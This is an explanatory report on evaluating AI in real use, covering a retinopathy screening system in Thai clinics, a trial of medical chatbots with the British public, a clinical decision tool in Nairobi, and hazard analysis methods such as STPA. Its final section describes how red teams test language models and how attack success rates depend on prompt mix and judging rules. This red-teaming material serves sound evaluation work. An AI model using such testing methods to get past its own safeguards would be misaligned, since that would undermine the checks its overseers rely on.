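Nobody watched Barcelona's analysts use their recruitment software, but Google researchers watched nurses in Thailand use the company's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy. The disease damages blood vessels in the eye and can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what the researchers found. Other teams have measured the system's accuracy several times, both before and after this study.

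Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, half of whom work in Bangkok. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and a specialist elsewhere looks at the pictures. Beede and colleagues found that nurses usually emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, then waited another week or two for an answer. The software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

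The system had done very well on stored photographs. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested it on photographs from 7,517 patients in the national screening programme. It caught 97 per cent of diseased eyes (its sensitivity), against 74 per cent for the programme's own graders, and cleared 96 per cent of healthy eyes (its specificity), against the graders' 98 per cent.

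The specialists who set the correct answers had mainly reviewed photographs that the software and the graders had graded differently. When Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues adjusted for this, sensitivity fell but remained higher for the software (86 per cent) than for the graders (61 per cent). They also left out 4,595 of 29,943 photographs (15 per cent) because the software, the grader or both had classed them as too poor to grade. They acknowledge that this exclusion may have inflated the software's results.

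### Eleven clinics

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in two provinces over eight months. They watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses about the work. Google studied the system's accuracy at the same time.

The main problem was the photographs that the laboratory test had left out. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of their pictures. Rejecting a blurred picture is cautious, since the blur may hide disease, but the study's rules required every patient with a rejected picture to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off. Nurses also sometimes lost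 time retaking or editing pictures.

The software also needed an internet connection to process each picture. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since six in the morning, while the clinic screened only ten people in the first two hours.

NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the accuracy study because of the time, cost and travel that an immediate referral could involve. If the patients who live furthest away stay out, the study will underestimate how hard it is for people to attend a referral, and this won't be visible in its data.

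The system also had benefits. One nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and Beede thought the tool made her "unstoppable". Before the system arrived, several nurses had hoped to use its results to support their readings, which doctors tended to dismiss.

The observations led Google to change the study's rules so that eye specialists reviewed rejected pictures alongside the patient's medical records before anyone had to travel. This could spare patients unnecessary journeys without any change to the model.

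The nurses may have been wrong about some of the rejected pictures. In the 2019 test, specialists reviewed a sample of photographs whose quality the software and a local grader had rated differently, and they agreed with the software's rating 71 per cent of the time. Fieldwork could show that rejections were common and how they affected patients, but not how many of the rejected pictures the software should have accepted.

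### Later tests of the same system

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) evaluates the system in live use on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. It is probably the accuracy study that ran alongside the fieldwork. For disease that threatens sight, the software had a sensitivity of 91 per cent, against 85 per cent for the retinal specialists who checked each picture, and the same specificity. The system referred 31.5 per cent of patients, whether for disease, poor eyesight or ungradable pictures.

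In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on that study, Yuan and Lee (2022) accept the accuracy results but call the expected benefits to care "implied but unproven". For example, nobody had shown that patients referred on the spot were more likely to attend the referral. They also point out that the study's second readers were retinal specialists, while the national programme relies on less specialised staff.

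The system has since screened more than 600,000 people in India. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites. Among gradable pictures, the software identified 97 per cent of severe cases as severe and graded the rest as moderate, which still led to a referral. This result may slightly overstate the software's accuracy, because the sample included only pictures on which three ophthalmologists could agree.

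| Evaluation | Disease to detect | Sensitivity | Specificity | Pictures too poor to grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pictures, Thailand (2019) | Moderate or worse | 97% | 96% | 15%, by the software, the grader or both |
| Live use, Thailand (2022) | Sight-threatening | 91% | 95% | 8% to 39%, by the software |
| Live use, India (2025) | Severe or worse | 97% | 96% | 21%, by the software |

The range for live use in Thailand comes from Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review for eye doctors.

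The accuracy results largely held up in live use, so MIT Technology Review's headline, which calls real life "a different story", is only half right. The software also kept rejecting pictures, and the accuracy figures don't count those rejections. Suppose 100 people with the disease attend a clinic. If the software rejects 21 per cent of pictures and catches 97 per cent of the disease in the rest, it will identify about 77 of them. The 21 whose pictures it rejected will get a diagnosis only if they make a second trip. If half of them do, the programme will find about 87 people in total, so its success depends on whether patients can afford to travel as well as on the model.

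The ophthalmologists who graded the Indian sample rejected only 13 per cent of the pictures as ungradable. If the sample is typical, the software rejected pictures from about 46,000 more people, out of 600,000, than specialists would have. It rejected the pictures of 33 per cent of patients over 60 and 15 per cent of younger patients. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers had set a strict quality threshold to keep the diagnoses accurate, and that a hospital could in principle change it. Rejecting difficult cases can therefore raise the software's accuracy score, which is hard to interpret without the rejection rate.

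### A trial of chatbots with the public

The nurses in Thailand only had to give the software a clear image, but someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has to decide which symptoms to mention and how to interpret the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. It appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in Nature Medicine in February 2026.

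Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home, revising each until they agreed on the right course of action. The options were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each case.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain through an online platform between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used chatbots based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and mostly chose a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the medical conditions behind the choice. The researchers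 collected responses until each group had 600.

The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models, with the same two questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
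| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Person chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher, which implies that somewhat under half of them succeeded, compared with about a third of chatbot users. Across all four groups, 43 per cent of the chosen courses of action were right, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the case was, so most mistakes were on the dangerous side.

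Random assignment made the people who got a chatbot similar to those who didn't, so the comparison between these groups is strong evidence that these chatbots did not help the public with these scenarios. The comparison with the models alone is a separate test, which the researchers added after publishing their plan for the trial. The difference there is much too large to be chance, but its size varies by question.

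At naming conditions, models alone scored on average at least 60 percentage points higher than people using them. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list and did not penalise wrong ones. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed five would have had many more chances to be right. The question about what to do is a fairer comparison because it allowed models and participants only one choice. The average gap on that question was about 12 points, and the difference was not statistically significant for Llama 3.

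The 12-point gap also matters more to patients, because they need to know whether to go to hospital more than they need to know what their illness is called. The models alone got that decision wrong 44 per cent of the time, so even people who understood their chatbot perfectly would often have done the wrong thing.

### Where the right answer was lost

The researchers searched the conversations for the names of conditions to see roughly where the loss happened. The models named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time on average when given the full text, but 69 per cent of the time in conversation, a loss of about 26 points. At least another 34 points were lost when people left a relevant condition out of their answer after the model had named it.

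Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* attributes the poor results to "how volunteers prompted them", which can explain only the first and smaller loss. The lists that people had to choose from help explain the second. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 per cent of these were correct. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 39 per cent were correct, so people did hardly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

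To find out why things went wrong, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of these people added symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the chatbot's reply could be. One person seemed to hold back details on purpose, to test the chatbot's suggestions against them.

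The chatbots also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the person supplied more detail. Two others focused on a single term that had little to do with the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

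One participant explained that they had trusted the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident". A count of correct answers would not show the difference between this person and someone who had weighed the symptoms carefully.

Thirty transcripts are enough to show that people leave things out, but too few to measure how often. Sixteen of the 30 had incomplete first messages, so even if the sample is typical, the true share could be anywhere from about 36 to 70 per cent. Reading the transcripts also doesn't establish how much of the gap each fault caused, because a person may have left out a symptom in a conversation that would have gone wrong anyway. Another experiment could test the explanations the transcripts suggest. For instance, researchers could randomly give some people a chatbot that interviews them before it answers. If missing information is the main cause of the first loss,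 that chatbot should name a relevant condition nearly as often as the model does alone.

The written scenarios may also have affected what people left out. Participants were paid £2.25 to read about somebody else's symptoms, and they passed on what seemed important. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it worse. Bean and colleagues used written cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they recommend more realistic tests once chatbots succeed at these.

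### Exam questions and simulated patients

Testing 1,298 people is slow and expensive, so a cheaper test that predicted the result would be valuable. Bean and colleagues tried two.

One was MedQA, a widely used set of questions from medical licensing exams, from which they picked 236 about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly passed, but in several cases a model scored over 80 per cent on questions about a condition while fewer than 20 per cent of the people using it got the matching scenario right. An exam question sets out all the relevant facts clearly, which the participants often failed to do.

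The other replaced the person with a language model, GPT-4o, which played a patient with no medical knowledge. It had to describe the symptoms in everyday words, keep messages short and ask the chatbot for help. The researchers ran each scenario ten times with each chatbot, for a total of 300 conversations.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the models alone and about a third for real people. The simulation therefore reproduced some of the drop in accuracy but greatly understated it. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57 per cent of the time, about as often as the models alone.

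They also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. When they scored ten points higher on a scenario, people scored only two to three points higher when choosing a course of action, and no higher when naming conditions. With perfect prediction, people would also have scored ten points higher on both tasks. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per chatbot.

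The likely reason is that the simulated patients were too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, the course of action was either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Real people differ in what they notice, what they already believe and how far they trust a machine, but here one model played every patient. Telling the model to have no medical knowledge may also not remove its knowledge of which symptoms matter. A simulation with more varied patients, based on real transcripts, might predict better, but researchers would first have to check it against real people.

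### Redesigning a tool in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most of the clinicians are clinical officers with three years of training and a supervised year of practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check clinicians' work for mistakes. Penda carried out the study with OpenAI, whose model the tool uses.

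In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians clicked a button when they wanted feedback. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases, gave the advice one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale in 85 of them, and found no unsafe advice. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60 per cent of visits, and the reviewers noted many cases in which a clinician ignored correct, practical advice.

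Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run in the background. It now checks the patient's record at each stage of the visit and shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. Penda changed the design in several ways after trying it out with staff.

- Penda first thought of running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. The check now runs as soon as the clinician finishes a section of the record.
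- Acknowledging one red warning could set off another check of an unfinished section, which produced another red warning. Engineers broke the loop.
- The tool gave too many red warnings about gaps in the patient's history. The warnings were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have meant too drastic a change in how Penda's clinicians recorded histories, so Penda made the threshold more lenient.

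The third change was meant to keep clinicians reading the tool's warnings, even though the tool would miss some real gaps. The stricter setting would have scored better on a test of whether each warning was medically correct.

Penda then gave the new version to about half of its clinicians and compared 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The difference grew after Penda started encouraging clinicians to use it.

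The doctors judged records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The largest drop, 32 per cent, was in errors in taking the patient's history, which fits that explanation. When Penda telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but most primary care patients recover anyway, so a real benefit could be hard to detect this way.

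The study also didn't compare the old design with the new one. It supports the claim that the redesigned tool reduced recorded errors, but it can't show how much of the reduction came from the redesign. The only evidence for that is the reviewers' notes and the trials with staff.

### Whether better models or interfaces will close the gap

The British participants used models from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people who use them will do better.

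There are two reasons to doubt that more medical knowledge would be enough. First, the models alone already named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time, which left little room for improvement. Second, Llama 3 was the best of the three at naming conditions alone and Command R+ the worst, but in conversations with people Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition slightly more often than Llama 3. This difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that Llama 3's advantage carried over to conversations.

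The user's medical expertise may not be enough either. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone. In another, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance, although the AI alone outperformed them.

A stronger model could, however, help a great deal with choosing what to do, since the older models were so often wrong on their own. Newer models may also be better at conversation. A chatbot that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, and then gave one clear recommendation instead of a list would address both losses in the trial. Finding out whether current chatbots do this well enough requires a test with real users rather than an exam.

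The Nairobi study somewhat supports the hope that better interfaces would help, because AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, one of the three models that failed to help the British public. At Penda, the model read the record directly, so nobody had to decide what information to enter, and colours showed clinicians which advice was urgent. But Penda's users were also trained clinicians, and the two studies measured different things, so it is impossible to say how much of the better result came from the interface.

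Neither study tested the models that people use today. Bean and colleagues have published their scenarios and data, so another team could repeat the trial with current chatbots. That team would need to write new scenarios, though, because newer models may have been trained on the published ones and the doctors' answers.

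## Hazard analysis: assessing risk from the organisation down to the model

Google's researchers and Penda Health found many of the problems with their medical tools by watching people use them. Hazard analysis is a way to look for such problems earlier by working out on paper how a system could cause harm. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with the organisation and works down to the model. It grew out of dissatisfaction with how engineers usually calculate risk.

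### Probability times severity

The usual definition of risk is the expected value of harm, which *Definitions and Terminology* traces to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham De Moivre. An analyst multiplies the probability of each harmful event by its severity and adds up the results. If a bank has a 2 per cent chance each year of a computer failure that would cost £500,000, the risk from that failure is £10,000 a year.

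The calculation needs a list of everything that could go wrong, a common unit for severity and a probability for each event. Many organisations instead rate severity and likelihood in words and plot each danger on a grid called a risk matrix. Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who developed STPA, thinks likelihood causes the most trouble. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, she calls it "impossible to predict with any accuracy". Past accidents may be a poor guide to a new system's risks because they happened to older systems, and people usually build a new system because the old ones no longer suit them.

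Engineers often assess a complex machine by estimating how often each component fails and combining the estimates. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that this works only if the components operate independently, behave the same way together as they do alone, and don't affect each other through feedback loops. The failures must also be random enough to have a probability. Valves that wear out come close to meeting these conditions, but software and people don't. Software errors, for example, aren't random, since they recur whenever the same circumstances do.

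Accidents can also happen when nothing has failed. A car rental company on the coast of Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the boats' movement set off the devices, and the cars blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived. The devices and the ferries worked as their designers intended, so nobody could have predicted the blockage from their failure rates.

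### STPA, step by step

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. People, organisations and machines direct one another and receive feedback, and the analyst looks for ways this could go wrong. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen personal loan applications. The model approves some, declines others and refers the rest to a loan officer.

First, the analysts name the losses that the people involved would find unacceptable, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. The bank's analysts might name three losses: the bank loses money on unpaid loans, borrowers sink into debt, and people who could afford a loan can't get one. The hazards would then be that the bank lends to people who can't afford the repayments, or refuses people who can. The choice of losses matters because if the bank listed only its own losses on unpaid loans, its analysts would have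 no reason to look for people it had wrongly refused.

Second, they draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback they receive.

| Controller | What it controls | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Credit committee | The score an applicant needs for approval | Monthly figures on missed repayments |
| Data team | The model's training and updates | Repayment records for approved loans |
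| Model | Which applications to approve, decline or refer | None until the data team retrains it |
| Branch manager | Officers' daily targets | Number of cases each officer closes |
| Loan officer | The decision on each referred application | News of approved loans that go unpaid |

This table already reveals a gap, because nobody receives any feedback about the people the bank refuses.

Third, the analysts ask how each control action could be unsafe. Thomas (2013) lists four standard types: a controller doesn't take an action that safety requires, takes an unsafe action, acts too early or too late, or stops an action too soon or continues it too long.

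| Type | Officer approves a referred application | Committee raises the score needed for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken | Officer turns down someone who can afford the loan | Committee leaves the score alone while missed repayments rise |
| Unsafe when taken | Officer approves someone who can't afford it | Committee raises it for every loan when only one kind is going unpaid |
| Wrong time | Approval comes after the applicant has borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate | Committee acts after a year of bad lending |
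| Wrong duration | Doesn't apply, since approval is a single act | Committee keeps the higher score long after a recession ends |

Fourth, they write scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about. An officer might turn down someone who can afford the loan for several reasons:

- The officer has a false picture of the case. The screen shows "referred" in red, and the officer takes it as a warning about the applicant, when the model simply had too little information about a self-employed person.
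- The officer's rules and targets favour refusal. An approval needs a written justification and takes 40 minutes, a refusal takes five, and the manager counts closed cases.
- Feedback is missing. The officer hears about every approved loan that goes unpaid but never about a refused applicant who would have repaid.

No accuracy test of the model would reveal this hazard. Suppose the model decides 800 of every 1,000 applications and gets 95 per cent of them right, making 40 mistakes. It refers the other 200 to officers, and 120 of those applicants would repay the loan. If the officers approve only 40 of the 200, they turn down at least 80 people who would have repaid, twice the number of mistakes the model made. The model was right to refer these applications, and deciding the other 800 perfectly would not prevent the officers' mistakes.

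The analysts then turn the scenarios into requirements. The screen must show why the model referred a case, officers must justify refusals as fully as approvals, and a second officer must re-examine a random sample of refusals every month. The bank can adopt all of these requirements without knowing how likely each scenario is.

### Starting from the components

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts start by listing a system's components, or the steps in a process, and ask how each could fail. They score the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the cause and the difficulty of noticing the failure, each from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores to get a "risk priority number".

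At the bank, the service that supplies applicants' salaries might return last year's figures. If the analysts score this 6 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 7 for difficulty of detection, the scores multiply to 168. A crash of the whole model might score 5 for severity, 3 for likelihood and only 1 for difficulty of detection, since everyone would notice it at once. Those scores multiply to 15, so the bank would deal with the salary figures first.

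The result looks more precise than it is, because the scores are only rankings. A disaster that scores 10, 2 and 4 and a nuisance that scores 4, 5 and 4 both have a product of 80.

FMEA can cover human steps too. Analysts who listed "officer reviews referred application" would probably think of wrongful refusals, but they would be less likely to find the reasons for them, because the manager's target and the missing feedback lie outside that step. Leveson and Thomas go further, writing that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario that traditional methods found, and others, at much lower cost. This claim needs independent confirmation, because they teach the method and, for evidence, refer readers to presentations at their own institution's workshops.

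### What machine-learning practitioners thought

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies whose work involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer explained FMEA using a car tyre and STPA using a new surgical technique, spending about five minutes on each introduction. A discussion of about ten minutes followed each one.

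The practitioners liked the structure of both methods because much of their own work was improvised. Several pointed out that FMEA doesn't prompt analysts to consider how people interact with a system, and many liked that STPA starts with the people affected. But social and ethical risks are difficult to score because, as one research scientist said, "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". Others wondered how to analyse a language model with no single purpose, or how to divide up a model whose functions have no clear boundaries inside it. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) offers one way to divide up a model. It extends STPA to the layers of a neural network and to its development process, and demonstrates the method on an automatic emergency braking system.

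The biggest obstacle to using these methods may be the companies. They reward product teams for launching products, and one product manager thought they would have to "hire an entirely new type of person" to do this work. Rismani and colleagues add that neither method can settle whether a technology is good for society. For example, analysts could make gender-classification software slightly safer without answering the objection to classifying gender automatically at all.

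These were first impressions from people with no expertise in safety engineering. They show that practitioners want more structure, but not that the methods find real problems. In an earlier study that Rismani and colleagues cite, Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools can't readily support machine learning.

The following year, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues tried both methods on text-to-image systems (*Beyond the ML Model*, 2023). They gathered information from 15 artists and eight people who had developed or evaluated such systems. They then applied each method to the preparation of training data, the assembly of the product and its use by a film-maker. Each of the six analyses took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours.

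Both methods revealed that a filter for removing non-English text might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the system might fail to depict what artists from those groups describe. Only STPA revealed that the ethics team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. It also uncovered a missing feedback loop, since the product team didn't see the results of the filter that checked finished images.

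Each method produced 47 possible problems, but this doesn't make the methods equally good. The lists were deliberately incomplete, and the same person led all six analyses, so ideas from one could easily have influenced the next. Rismani and colleagues compared the results with published research and press reports but did not check whether the new problems had occurred at any company.

### Fairness hazards in two hiring processes

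Broccia, Lelii and colleagues went further in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (August 2026) by asking organisations to respond to the results. They adapted an older engineering method that rates the severity and likelihood of hazards in words, and applied it to hiring at an international machinery manufacturer based in Belgium, with about 2,000 staff, and at a Swiss university school with about 150.

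The procedure had five phases. The researchers spent two hours asking staff how hiring worked, drew the process as a flow chart, and asked the staff to correct any mistakes. Two researchers separately marked possible hazards on printed copies of the chart, then agreed on a list and proposed a remedy for each. Finally, the staff commented on each hazard and remedy.

The analysis identified 15 hazards at the company and 14 at the school. Only four of the 29 involved AI. One was that candidates may find the school's interview questions familiar if they prepare with the same language model the school uses to write them. Most of the other 25 concerned ordinary habits, such as giving a job to an internal candidate without considering anyone else, or letting senior members dominate a selection committee.

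The staff's corrections were as informative as the list. The researchers had written that nobody at the school was responsible for checking the whole process. A manager replied that she was responsible for it for professorships, and that no appointment could be made without the required signatures. The company's director agreed that the layout of a CV could influence reviewers, but rejected a standard application form as too impersonal.

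The school's managers also named a hazard that the researchers had missed, in informal staffing arrangements missing from the flow chart. The company's director thought the analysis had left out nothing important, but her feedback session lasted only 30 minutes, or about two minutes per hazard, while the school's lasted two hours. The difference may therefore reflect the time available rather than the quality of the analysis.

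Only three employees took part, all responsible for hiring, and the researchers did not consult any candidates. They also did not test whether the remedies made hiring fairer or whether the risk ratings were reliable. The ratings did not affect which hazards received a remedy, because the researchers proposed one for every hazard.

### Lessons from disasters

In *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026), Kroll, Smart and colleagues argue that AI developers are repeating mistakes that led to well-known disasters. AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates one kind of case from another. The title adapts Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a 1965 book that turned attention from drivers' mistakes to the design of their cars. In the view of Kroll and colleagues, people usually knew about the danger before a disaster and their organisations failed to act on it, so disasters are not freak accidents.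 They describe six recurring patterns.

| Pattern | Example from Kroll and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Misjudging risk | NASA launched the Challenger space shuttle despite engineers' warnings about cold weather |
| Bad incentives | Under business pressure, Boeing held back safety work on a new system in its 737 MAX |
| Constant rush | The US Navy cut safety work from the submarine Scorpion's overhaul to return it to service sooner, and it was later lost |
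| Suppressing bad news | Silicon Valley Bank's own test revealed a danger from rising interest rates, and the bank changed the test's assumptions |
| Assuming that safe parts make a safe system | Chernobyl's operators insisted that they had followed procedure, and investigators found no single failed component |
| Passing responsibility down | After an Uber test car killed a woman with a bicycle in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver |

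The invented bank fits the last two patterns. Its model works as designed, and if the wrongful refusals were discovered, managers would probably blame the loan officers.

The evidence for these patterns is weaker than the stories suggest, because Kroll and colleagues start from disasters and look back for causes. They say that the same conditions are widespread in the technology industry, where most companies have not had a disaster. Estimating how much a rushed culture raises the risk would require comparing similar organisations with and without such a culture, as the Tavistock researchers compared two coal faces.

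The argument also shows a limit of hazard analysis. If NASA's engineers already knew about the danger, one more report might not have stopped the launch. Kroll and colleagues recognise this, and argue that critics need protection and real influence over decisions. Their most practical example comes from the teams that keep large websites running. These teams agree with managers how much failure is acceptable, and if a site exceeds this "error budget", new features have to wait. The limit is useful because everyone accepts it before there is a product to launch. Managers can overrule it, but they must then account for doing so.

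### Analysts' judgement and incomplete lists

Critics object that the results of a hazard analysis depend on who carries it out. The fairness study supports this objection, since its two analysts worked separately and only seven of the company's 15 hazards and six of the school's 14 were found by both. Broccia and colleagues recommend teams that combine outsiders with people who know the process well. A probabilistic assessment has the same problem, because somebody has to think of an event before anyone can estimate its probability.

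It is also hard to know when a list is complete. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for scenarios so that reviewers can look for gaps by checking whether the analysts considered every control action in the diagram. This won't help if the diagram is incomplete, as the flow chart of the Swiss school's hiring was.

The overlap between two analysts' lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by trapping twice and counting how many animals they catch both times. At the company, one analyst found nine hazards and the other 13, with seven in common, which suggests a total of about 9 × 13 ÷ 7, or 17. At the school, the same calculation gives 16 or 17. Each pair's combined list would be missing two or three hazards. The true number is probably higher, since analysts with similar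 backgrounds tend to overlook the same things.

Kroll and colleagues warn that a more detailed analysis can make this worse, because people may wrongly assume a system is safe because it passed.

### Whether to estimate probabilities

STPA doesn't produce probabilities, which is a problem for a bank that has 50 scenarios and can afford to deal with only five. Leveson replies that a bad estimate is worse than none. She and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose maker calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson argues that the assumptions about accident causes used in standard probabilistic methods are no longer complete. She would rather redesign a system so that a hazard can't arise, which doesn't require knowing its probability.

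One advantage of a numerical estimate is that it is much easier to disprove than a list of things that could happen. The battery manufacturer's estimate, for example, was specific enough for two malfunctions to cast serious doubt on it.

Advocates of quantitative risk modelling for AI argue that decision-makers can't avoid judging likelihood, because they do so whenever they fix one problem before another. Writing the judgement as a number lets other people challenge it. It also lets a company or regulator set a limit in advance and compare very different dangers. Whether to use numbers matters to AI companies that write risk reports on their own models. Quantitative modellers need scenarios too. To estimate the risk that criminals will misuse a model, they might ask how many will try, how many more will succeed with its help, and how much harm each success would cause. Tests of the model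 can inform some of these estimates, and experts supply ranges for the rest.

Even wide ranges can be enough to make a decision. Suppose the bank's analysts estimate abolishing the daily target would prevent 30 to 60 wrongful refusals in every 1,000 applications, while a better model would prevent 5 to 15. The bank should abolish the target first, whichever figures in those ranges are right.

Long chains of estimates are less useful. If a scenario has five steps and each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the final figure could be wrong by a factor of 243. Independent errors would partly cancel out and reduce the likely factor to about 12, but that is still too large an error to show whether a risk falls below most limits. Some analysts who use STPA compromise by rating how well the safeguards work instead of how likely the accident is.

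The better approach therefore depends on how soon experience can correct the estimates. The bank could re-examine a few hundred refusals and replace its guesses with counts within months. A catastrophe that has never happened leaves no cases to count, and a precise probability for one deserves little trust. Analysts can still name it as a loss and work out which decisions could lead to it. STPA is not limited to losses that have already occurred, although Kroll and colleagues reject concern about hypothetical future AI as a distraction from present harms.

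## How red teams for language models decide what counts as harm

Hazard analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent. People who red-team a language model also have to decide what counts as harm, but many adopt someone else's definition. It may come from the creator of a published set of test questions, a client, or a government agency with a list of banned words. Two teams using different definitions can get very different results from the same model.

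### From choosing a target to judging an answer

Practice varies a lot, but most projects go through similar steps.

1. The team or its client chooses a model or product to test. Some teams get a version without its usual safeguards.
2. They decide which harms to look for, such as hate speech, help with weapons or leaks of private information.
3. They write prompts (the messages a user sends to a model), reuse a published set, or collect prompts from real conversations.
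4. They send the prompts, once or many times, and save the answers.
5. A judge decides whether each answer is harmful. The judge may be a person, a simple rule such as a search for certain words, or another language model.
6. They count the harmful answers and report them, sometimes with proposals for preventing them.

Red teams usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. If 30 of 200 prompts produce an answer that the judge counts as harmful, the rate is 15 per cent.

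A red team's attack success rate, the share of its prompts that get a response judged harmful, depends on the prompts and the judge as well as the model. Suppose a model refuses 90 of every 100 requests for help with weapons, answers five inaccurately and answers five accurately. When users ask for copyrighted song lyrics, it refuses 40 of every 100 requests, gets 20 wrong and reproduces 40 correctly. One team sends it 80 prompts about weapons and 20 about lyrics, while another sends 20 about weapons and 80 about lyrics. If the judge counts every answer other than a refusal as harmful, the first team should expect a rate of 20% and the second 50%. If the judge counts only accurate answers, the expected rates are 12% and 33%.

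| What the judge counts as a success | 80 weapons, 20 lyrics | 20 weapons, 80 lyrics |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer that isn't a refusal | 20% | 50% |
| Accurate answers only | 12% | 33% |
| Accurate answers about weapons only | 4% | 1% |

The model behaves the same way throughout, but its attack success rate ranges from 1 to 50 per cent. The second team's prompts make the model look more dangerous if lyrics count as harm, and safer if they don't.

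Researchers routinely compare attack success rates to argue that one model is safer than another or that a new safeguard works. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these comparisons don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, and find that comparisons of attack success rates often contain similar mismatches.

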